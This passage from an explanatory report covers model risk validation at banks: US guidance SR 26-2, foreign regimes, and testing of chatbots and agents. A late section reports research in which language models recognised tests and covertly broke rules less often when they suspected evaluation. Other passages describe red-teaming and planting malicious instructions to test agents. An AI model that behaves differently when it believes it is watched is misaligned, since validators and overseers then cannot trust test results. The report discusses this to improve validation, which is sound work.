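where *a* moves all the estimates up or down and *b* spreads them out or draws them together. In the recession example, setting *b* to 1 and multiplying everyone's odds by about 2.15 brings the average estimate from 4.5% to 9%. An applicant whose old estimate was 5% now gets just over 10% and crosses the lender's cut-off, so even a purely statistical correction changes who gets a loan.

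Recalibration can't help if the model has started ranking people badly, because the order of the scores stays the same. The developers then have to rebuild the model, which takes longer and needs more data. The old model can also influence the new data, since they include only the borrowers it approved, at the interest rates it helped to set.

Some models aren't worth rebuilding. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, some can be expected to have a limited life because they deteriorate beyond repair, a better method appears, or clinical practice changes. Before switching off its model, the lender needs to decide what will replace it and test that too, because loan officers working without a model also make mistakes.

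## What do regulators ask validators to show?

Most regulators ask for a stated purpose, suitable data, tests against real outcomes, and monitoring once the model is in use. They differ more on who has to produce this evidence, whose harm it has to cover, and what happens if it is missing.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The US guidance of 17 April 2026 is called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. It keeps the structure of SR 11-7, but the regulators ask for less.

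| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates | Only a "complex" method of this kind, not simple arithmetic or rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Which banks | All that the agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
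| Which harms | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Conceptual soundness | Theory and logic, supported by research and industry practice | Theory for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking for others |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built the model nor use it | Experts independent enough to be objective |

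Under the new definition, a scorecard that gives loan applicants points for income and time in a job is still a model, even if staff add up the points by hand, because the points come from statistical analysis. A manager's rule of thumb that refuses anyone with three missed payments is not a model, so the guidance no longer gives anyone a reason to validate it, even though it could turn away as many good borrowers as a bad model would.

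A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still fall within the guidance if it relies on many complex models or does business that community banks traditionally don't. For most small banks, the change had already begun in 2025, when the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

Larger banks are supposed to match their effort to each model's materiality. The Federal Reserve defines materiality by the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the output affects business decisions. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to list it, monitor it, and watch for changes that would make it matter more. SR 11-7 also let rigour vary with importance, but it was less clear about how little a bank could do. One weakness is that a bank can measure exposure by portfolio size, so a model that wrongly refuses many self-employed applicants could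 look immaterial because the bank lends so little to them.

SR 26-2 changes the guidance on independence less than it seems to. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the organisation chart, but SR 11-7 had already said to judge independence by actions and outcomes. Under SR 26-2, reviewers should still have enough standing to get a model changed. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* quotes a practitioner, Oden, who thinks banks can justify using outside validators who have the expertise and authority to challenge the developers. This could help a mid-sized bank that can't hire specialists in every kind of model.

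The most disputed sentence in the guidance is that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. If a bank has never back-tested the model that sets its reserves, for example, an examiner can't object merely because the guidance recommends back-testing. The examiner has to show that relying on the untested model is unsafe, which takes more work and gives the bank more to dispute.

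This limit wasn't formally new. The footnote cites rules the agencies adopted in 2021, which already barred examiners from criticising a bank just for departing from guidance. Those rules covered SR 11-7 for its last five years. The agencies have now put the limit in the guidance itself, where bank executives will read it.

### What the agencies left out

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out several steps with tools and limited human direction. The agencies say they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to use their existing risk management to decide what controls these systems need. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, such as boosted-tree credit models.

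The agencies said in April that they would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". The security company DefenseStorm (2026) noted that the request had not appeared by mid-June, and the consulting firm Charles River Associates still called it "planned" on 9 July in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). It still doesn't seem to have come out by early December. Meanwhile, the OCC has given its examiners a framework for these systems. The framework sets no expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

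### Relief from box-ticking, or weaker validators?

The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of its effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the revision in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies may need a different approach. She wants supervisors to concentrate on problems that could make a bank fail.

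Validators have good reason to concentrate on the models that carry the most risk. Suppose a bank has 400 models and its validators have 8,000 hours a year. If they divide the time equally, each model gets 20 hours, which is enough to read the documents but probably not to rebuild the data or test another target. If 40 models carry most of the risk, the validators could spend 150 hours on each of those and still have more than five hours for each of the others. The benefit depends on the bank correctly identifying those 40 models.

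Bowman's complaint about scope also has some basis in the old definition. SR 11-7 covered methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a chatbot that drafts letters to customers doesn't obviously produce any. But not all banks had asked for an exclusion. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, told the White House science office in October 2025 that the principles of model risk management should apply to banks' use of AI. The CBA (2025) objected that supervisors interpreted the guidance inconsistently. An exclusion removes the shared principles along with the inconsistent interpretations.

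*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, makes roughly this complaint. It accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects and that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but it objects that the agencies did not replace it. It also notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and that too few people were in a position to challenge those models.

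State attorneys general have taken the dispute to Congress and want lawmakers to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies on agentic AI, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on regulators to scrap a wider set of policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She said the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

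The worry about leverage applies to ordinary models too. A validator who wants to delay a profitable model has to persuade people who outrank them. Under SR 11-7, the validator could say that examiners would probably cite the bank if it went ahead. That threat helped persuade executives even when they found the technical case hard to follow. Now the validator has to convince them that the fault itself will cost the bank money, which will be hardest when the people harmed are rejected applicants.

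Others think examiners still have plenty of influence. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the lack of definitive guidance doesn't remove banks' obligation to face the risks. Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, says in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relays a Reuters report from June that examiners were raising AI in routine examinations.

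Some practitioners told CRA (2026) they were relieved that the guidance tied effort more closely to risk, but concerned about the AI exclusion and the rewritten section on vendor models. CRA reads that section as stricter than before, because banks are supposed to understand a vendor model's design, development data and conceptual soundness even though the vendor may keep the code secret. Banks were already supposed to get developmental evidence from vendors under SR 11-7, but a small team that buys most of its models may find this demand the hardest to meet.

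Neither document was ever legally binding, so the effect of the revision will depend mostly on what examiners do. Validators will lose little if examiners keep asking for back-tests and treating their absence as a sign of unsafe practice. But if examiners stop asking, a bank could let its validation team shrink while still following the new guidance fully.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other financial supervisors have mostly moved the opposite way, towards covering more institutions and more kinds of AI. The table compares their regimes with those of the US and the EU, and with a voluntary US framework. It also shows how each would treat a small bank that uses a machine-learned model to score loan applicants.

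| Regime | Force | Generative AI | The small bank's loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Guidance, with no criticism for non-compliance alone | Excluded | Usually outside |
| UK: SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations, in effect since May 2024 | No exclusion | Outside, unless the bank has permission to calculate its capital with its own models |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | Supervisory expectations from May 2027 | No exclusion | Covered |
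| Singapore: guidelines proposed in November 2025 | Guidelines that can affect how the supervisor rates an institution | Covered | Covered, in proportion to risk |
| EU: AI Act | Law, with fines | Covered if the use is high-risk | Covered as high-risk |
| US: NIST framework | Voluntary | Covered | Up to the bank |

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out five principles in its 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage from a weak model, such as adjusting its output. The PRA defines a model more widely than US regulators do because it includes qualitative outputs, so a system that sorts customers' complaints into "urgent" and "routine" could count. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for rule-based methods that have a material effect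 on decisions. The manager's rule about three missed payments might therefore get a review in the UK that it would no longer get in the US.

SS1/23 also requires each bank to name a senior manager who answers for its whole framework for managing model risk. If a validator's warnings are ignored, that manager has to explain why. The PRA told banks to assess themselves against the principles and draw up plans to fix any gaps.

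Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It applies to banks and insurers of any size. OSFI's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, as well as methods based on expert judgment. Institutions give each model a risk rating, which determines how thoroughly they have to review, document and monitor it. A small lender can therefore do much less work on a minor model than on the one that approves its loans.

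The Monetary Authority of Singapore's proposal is specific to AI, explicitly including generative AI and AI agents, and covers every financial institution the authority regulates. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Rating reliance is useful because the same model, used on portfolios of the same size, poses more risk at a bank where nobody checks its decisions than at one where loan officers check every decision. The proposed controls cover fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing and monitoring, and institutions would have a year to prepare after the final version is issued.

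### The EU AI Act

Bank supervisors mainly want to stop models from harming banks, while the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including scoring people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits.

The main duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it. Article 10 requires the data for building and testing a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must look for biases likely to harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A provider that used medical spending as a measure of illness would have to state that assumption, and a reviewer could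 then question it.

The same article requires data that reflect the place and circumstances in which people will use the system. A lender that trained its model on data about city workers could not simply use it to assess farmers. Under Article 42, regulators presume that a provider has met this requirement if it trained and tested the system on data from the intended setting.

Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act cover testing and accuracy. Providers have to test a system before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds they chose in advance to suit the system's purpose. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum AUC or error rate. Providers have to state the level of accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions also have to include performance for specific groups. A buyer can compare these figures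 with its own results.

Providers may also run field trials before launch, with safeguards that generally include participants' consent. Article 60 limits such a trial to six months, extendable once by another six. The lender counts defaults over twelve months, so even the longest trial would give complete results only for loans made at the very start, and the lender would have to rely on early-warning measures.

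An organisation that buys a high-risk system has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. Lenders that score people's credit must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

The Act is stricter than the banking guidance in most ways, but weaker on independence. Providers of systems for credit, hiring and benefits check their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the result. Unlike bank supervisors, the Act doesn't require a reviewer with the standing to get a model changed. An independent review at a bank in London could therefore pay little attention to rejected applicants, while a software company in Paris has to study them but can assess its own compliance.

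A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

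### NIST's voluntary framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has no legal force of its own. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means establishing what a system is for, who it could affect and what could go wrong. Measuring means testing for those problems, and managing means deciding what to do about them. Governing covers the policies and responsibilities behind the other three.

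On paper, NIST's framework comes closest to combining the two approaches. It covers harm to individuals and communities as well as to organisations, and it recommends involving assessors who did not build the system. It says developers should demonstrate performance in conditions similar to real use and document how far the results can be generalised. It also lists construct validation as something to consider, a term few other regulators use. In 2024, NIST added a companion document on generative AI.

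An organisation can adopt the NIST framework's vocabulary and skip the difficult tests, because the framework sets no thresholds and nobody inspects the results. It can still gain force indirectly, as in Texas, where a company can use substantial compliance with NIST's guidance as part of a defence under a state AI law that took effect in January 2026. DefenseStorm recommends that banks use the framework, along with a version the Cyber Risk Institute adapted for financial firms, to govern the AI tools that SR 26-2 leaves out. A validator at a US bank could cite either one to argue for testing a chatbot, but would not have a regulator's backing.

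## Can generative and agentic AI be validated in the same way?

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot to its website. The chatbot uses an outside vendor's language model, looks up the lender's loan terms and generates answers to customers' questions. If it tells a customer that she can repay early for free when there is a fee, she loses money and the lender may have to compensate her. US bank regulators left systems like this out of SR 26-2. A validator can still ask the same questions about the chatbot as about the loan model, but good answers are harder to get.

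### What carries over and what breaks

The loan model turns a fixed list of inputs into one number, which validators can check against the borrower's later behaviour. The chatbot accepts any question and can produce any text. No later event shows whether it explained early repayment well, so somebody has to judge the answer. Two differently worded answers can both be right, and an answer can leave out the fee even if every sentence in it is true.

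Test results are less reliable when a model's training data is undisclosed. The lender knew that its 1,000 held-out loans had not been used to build the loan model. Vendors seldom disclose all of a language model's training data, so a validator can't rule out that the data included the questions and answers from a public test. The safest remedy is to write new questions from the lender's own documents and keep them private.

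The chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time, because the model picks its words partly at random. Developers can turn off most of this randomness, but that may only make the errors repeatable. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. With the randomness nearly off, its advice became more consistent, but it kept underrating urgent cases.

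The prompt, the standing instructions that developers give the model, also needs validating. If an employee adds "keep answers short", the chatbot may start leaving out the sentence about fees. The vendor can also change the model without telling the lender. To detect this, the lender could rerun 300 fixed questions every week and compare each answer with the previous week's. The total score wouldn't change if an update fixed ten answers and broke ten others.

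Finally, one language model can do many jobs. Staff could use it to summarise complaints, draft letters and explain refusals, but doing one well is weak evidence that it will do the others well. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) therefore treats one specific use of a complete system as the thing to validate. The system includes the model, the prompts, the documents it searches, its tools and filters, and the people who review its output. Developers freeze all of this before the test, and any later change is a reason to test again.

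### Eleven tests for a language model

In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked out how to apply SR 11-7 to language models. They work at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, but the views in the paper are their own. They propose six reviews of conceptual soundness and five of outcomes. The table applies the reviews to the lender's chatbot and lists a weakness of each.

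| Review | What the validator does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *Conceptual soundness* | | |
| Published evidence | Reads research on the vendor's model and asks why the lender chose it | Other people's uses may differ |
| Data quality | Looks for leaks of personal data, and checks that test questions resemble customers' questions | The vendor's training data stay out of reach |
| Specification | Asks for the reasons behind the prompt, any extra training and the randomness settings | Developers may have found them by trial and error |
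| Explainability | Traces each fact in an answer to a source document | Explains single answers, not the model |
| Fairness | Compares answers given to different groups | The lender may not know who belongs to which group |
| Benchmarking | Compares the chatbot with a simpler tool | The simpler tool may handle fewer questions |
| *Outcomes analysis* | | |
| Performance and replication | Scores answers for accuracy, completeness and relevance, and tries to reproduce them | Somebody has to do the scoring |
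| Robustness | Rewords or misspells questions and reorders the source documents | Covers only the changes the tester thought of |
| Weak spots | Groups similar questions and looks for groups with many errors | Small groups give uncertain rates |
| Hallucination | Looks for plausible statements that are false or unsupported | Automated checks make mistakes |
| Toxicity | Runs many answers through software that detects offensive language | That software needs validating too |

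Most of these are familiar from the loan model. Benchmarking may be even more useful here, because the simpler tool could show customers the relevant paragraph of the loan terms. If it answers nearly as many questions, the lender has little reason to accept the risk of invented answers.

Explainability is the part of conventional model validation that transfers least well to generative models. Tools such as SHAP can score how much individual words influence an output, but this is slow and reveals little about meaning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues concede that explaining a generative model's behaviour more generally may require a new idea of what an explanation is.

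Hallucination has no close counterpart in the loan model. The paper describes three automated checks for it. The first uses a second model to test whether an answer contradicts its source. The second repeats the same question several times and flags disagreement between the answers. The third turns the key facts in an answer into questions, has a model answer them separately, and compares the results. All three can miss errors in the source documents, so the validator has to check the documents as well as the answers. For example, if the lender raised its early-repayment fee in March but left the old terms in the chatbot's document store, the chatbot will give the old fee every time, and its answers will match its source.

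### Do public benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A review of published evidence will lean heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% included a definition of the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 53% offered some evidence of construct validity. These figures are approximate because pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately when they coded the same papers.

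The choice of questions can narrow what a benchmark score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers, such as those in a customer's question about the interest on $13,847.52 at 11.3%.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. They should also agree with each other more than with benchmarks of something else, a property called discriminant validity. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and other capabilities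 often agreed with benchmarks of other concepts as strongly as with benchmarks of their own. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared subject.

Two good safety benchmarks can agree only weakly, because research groups can define "safety" differently and each measure its own version well. The results for BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, are more worrying for anyone who buys a model. Models' rankings on its accuracy score matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. A vendor could therefore show the lender an improved bias score when the model had mainly become better at reasoning.

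### Human graders and automated judges

The lender will have to grade its own chatbot's answers. Under Ali and colleagues' protocol, at least two people who know the work grade each answer without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a third settles disagreements. The graders need a written rubric with criteria such as "fails if it omits a fee that applies".

Raw agreement between graders can flatter them. Suppose one grader fails 10% of answers and the other passes everything. They agree on 90%, although the second grader has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

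κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here chance alone would produce 90% agreement, so kappa is 0. Ali and colleagues would use a measure to approve a system only if kappa is at least 0.6. If it is lower, they would rewrite the rubric, because the graders evidently don't agree on what counts as a failure.

Human grading is slow, so developers often use another language model as a judge. These judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers from their own model. A validator can test for the first two biases by padding an answer with empty sentences or swapping the order of two answers, then checking whether the grade changes. Two automated judges that agree may share a bias, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human grades.

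To calibrate a judge, the validator has people grade a random sample of the same answers and uses the difference to correct the judge's total:

corrected failure rate = judge's rate on all answers − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge fails 7% of 1,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it fails 12 (6%), while human graders fail the same 12 and 8 more (10%). The corrected rate is 7 + (10 − 6), or 11%. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 4 using the 200 human grades alone. The margin narrows more with a better judge. A poor judge narrows it very little but doesn't bias the result, provided that the sample is random and the human grades are right. The correction fails if staff pick answers that look interesting instead of sampling at random.

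### How many clean trials are enough?

A developer may report that the chatbot answered a dangerous question safely 12 times out of 12. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

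| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

So 12 clean trials are compatible with a system that fails more than one time in five. If the chatbot handles 10,000 such questions a year, even 299 clean trials are compatible with about 100 failures a year. If one trial fails, the validator needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support a failure rate limit of 1%.

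The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use and don't share a cause of failure. If the developers ran 12 questions 25 times each, they have 300 trials but evidence about only 12 questions. The lender should draw its questions from what customers really ask, and test rare but dangerous ones separately, because a random sample would contain hardly any.

### A pilot at a global bank

Ali and colleagues tried their method on three kinds of work at an unnamed global bank. The most complete results are for credit memos, which set out the case for lending to a company. Analysts uploaded company filings and research, and the system drafted a section of the memo, with citations, for them to edit. People graded the drafts.

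| Measure | Target | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that the text used | Over 70% | 88% | 76% |
| Key points included | Over 55% | 99% | 96% |
| Sentences without support in the sources | Under 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Credit-policy requirements found | Over 80% | 80% | 95% |

These apparently good results are uncertain because the graders weren't always blind to who had written what, and the bank didn't record how well they agreed or how many items they graded. If the 1.6% came from 16 unsupported sentences in 1,000, the 95% interval is about 1.0% to 2.6%. If it came from 2 in 125, the interval extends to 5.6%, and the bank hasn't shown that the system meets the target.

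A low error rate per sentence can also leave errors in many documents. In a 60-sentence draft, a rate of 1.6% works out to about one unsupported sentence. If these errors occurred independently, 62% of drafts would contain at least one.

The bank was relying on its analysts to catch those errors. Ali and colleagues suggest measuring how well reviewers do this by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. If reviewers catch 70%, about one unsupported sentence will survive in every three or four drafts. The researchers suspect that the real catch rate is lower and falls as drafts improve. Neither they nor the bank has tested this, so nobody knows how much protection the bank's human review provides.

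In another part of the pilot, the system rewrote internal procedures. Staff estimated that finishing each rewrite took 2.9 hours, compared with 27.4 hours to do the whole job by hand. But nobody checked whether the rewrites were faithful to the originals, and if one omitted a required step without anyone noticing, the harm could far outweigh the time saved.

Writing down the test plan may have been the most useful step, because it revealed that two thresholds had been swapped and that the model would have evaluated its own output for hallucinations.

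### The model alone and people using it

Grading a system's answers still doesn't account for the person asking. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

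Given the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and identified relevant conditions significantly more often.

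The transcripts show that information got lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out relevant information. Second, many people who had received a correct suggestion didn't include it in their answer, perhaps because it came mixed with wrong ones. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

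Tests without human participants would not have predicted this. For some conditions, the models scored over 80% on medical exam questions, but people using the models in the study scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the results were better than those from real people and only weakly related to them.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers a likely reason. Exam questions present cases with the relevant facts already picked out, whereas a doctor has to find those facts by taking the patient's history. In one older study of 80 outpatients, the referral letter and history were enough for doctors to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

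The trial is limited because its participants were imagining an illness and all three models are now old. A newer model may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that, so it would take another trial with people to find out.

Test format can affect results even when no human users take part. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to recommend how urgently people should see a clinician, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined its advice. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, in more than half of the emergency cases the system recommended getting care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failure rates depend partly on how testers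 ask the question. It compared structured tests with messages like those a patient might write, with no list of answers. A validator should probably test in the format that customers will use and report results from other formats separately.

Field trials can also show that a system that helps in principle changes little in practice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, in which 103 clinical officers worked with or without a language model's help. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with help and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with help, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign of harm, and it can't rule out a useful benefit.

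### Three levels of testing in NIST's ARIA programme

NIST launched the ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) research programme in 2024 to study AI systems at three levels. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its developers claim. In red teaming, testers try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily would. One task in the pilot required systems to discuss television series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for withholding other kinds of information.

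The lender could test its chatbot the same way. In model testing, staff would ask it 300 prepared questions about loan terms. Red-teamers would try to get it to reveal a customer's balance, perhaps by pretending to be her husband. In a field test, customers would use it to work out the cost of repaying early, and the lender would check whether they got it right. A chatbot could pass the first two tests and fail the field test because customers don't mention which loan they have.

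### Agents that act

Suppose the lender now lets the chatbot change payment dates. The chatbot has become an agent, and checking that its final result is correct is no longer enough. It could move a payment to the date the customer wanted without checking who she is, and the same omission could let a fraudster change someone else's payment. Ali and colleagues therefore want validators to grade the whole record of steps, including which tools the agent used and whether it stopped for approval when it should have. They also want validators to hide malicious instructions in the material the agent reads, to see whether it follows them.

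Errors accumulate over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and it never corrects one. Running each task several times is therefore more informative than running it once. Ali and colleagues cite a benchmark on which agents that succeeded 60% of the time on one try might succeed on all of eight tries only 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been under 2%, so the agents must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. A validator who identifies the dependable tasks can restrict an agent to them.

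Several agents working together can cause harm that no test of a single agent would reveal. One agent at the lender might have permission to update addresses, and another to post new account passwords to the address on file. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let a fraudster take over an account by fooling the first agent.

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, give an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has short credit histories, so its scores are less certain. Each agent subtracts points for uncertainty. With a cut-off of 600, an applicant with a score of 620 and a deduction of 10 gets a loan, and one with the same score and a deduction of 30 doesn't. Every agent treats applicants with equal final scores equally, and so passes its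 own check, but the group with short histories gets fewer loans.

This is limited evidence about groups of agents, because a single agent with the same rule would produce the same gap. The fault is a weak check, and comparing approval rates by group would have caught the gap. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result modest and offer it as a reason to monitor combined outcomes, not as evidence from a working bank. A validator can test interaction more directly by comparing the success rate of the whole chain with the rates of its parts. If three agents each succeed 95% of the time, the chain should succeed about 86% of the time. If it succeeds only 70% of the time, the agents are probably causing problems for one another.

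### The OCC's examiner framework

Lenders can't test every use this thoroughly, so they need a way to decide which ones to test this way. The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) introduced the framework that OCC examiners now use for generative and agentic systems. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, following a presidential executive order. The term covers ordinary chatbots and doesn't imply abilities beyond a person's.

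The framework suggests classifying a use by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less than these factors. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By this standard, the lender's chatbot would need much closer validation once it could change payment dates, even though its language model was the same.

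The framework groups its advice under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. As Morrison Foerster explains, it distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who monitors the system and can step in. The volume of work affects which is realistic. If the agent makes 2,000 changes a day, one employee approving them in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each, so the approvals would give the lender false comfort.

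Ranking uses by consequence seems sensible, and it avoids a weakness of SR 26-2, under which a bank might treat a model as minor because little money depends on it. The framework's factors include effects on customers and whether a decision can be reversed. But the framework mostly describes what banks "may" do, and it lets each bank decide how much evidence a high-risk use needs.

### When a model recognises the test

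Every method described so far assumes that a system behaves in a test as it will in use. For language models this is increasingly doubtful. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models and people were both better at spotting tests of agents than tests of chatbots. Newer models are probably better at telling tests from real use.

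There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers edited that reasoning to strengthen the suspicion, the models covertly broke rules less often, and when they weakened it, the models did so more often.

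If an agent can recognise tests, passing them is weaker evidence that it rarely fails in ordinary use. Suppose an agent passes 299 trials but recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves well in those however it would ordinarily behave. Only the other 30 or so trials are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, instead of 1%. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no upper limit on its ordinary failure rate, and more trials of the same kind won't help. Nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises, because it can recognise one without mentioning it.

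Validators can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by building them from real customer conversations and account records. They can also run the agent silently on live requests, though it may detect that its actions have no effect. Blind audits with planted faults can show how often a particular set of tests would miss a fault. After launch, the lender can check a random sample of what the agent did.

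Validation can also rely less on the agent's behaviour. If separate software blocks any refund above $50, the limit applies whether or not the model detects that it is being tested, and the validator can check that software in the ordinary way.

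## Does independent validation work in practice?

Effective challenge should improve a model because the reviewer has no stake in it, understands it and can get it changed. Nobody seems to have tested this by randomly assigning some models to independent review and others to none. Most of the evidence comes from cases in which somebody re-examined models that had already passed.

Outside reviewers have sometimes prompted improvements. The manufacturer of the health-cost model tried a better target after researchers shared their results. Epic's second sepsis model came out the year after the Michigan study and dropped the billing-code definition that the researchers had criticised. But those reviewers had university posts and could publish what they found, whereas most validators work for the organisation whose models they review.

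### Incentives: German banks and their capital

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank could use its own models to calculate the capital each loan required. A lower estimated probability of default meant a lower requirement, so the bank gained from underestimating risk. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and they delayed approval until they were satisfied it was reliable.

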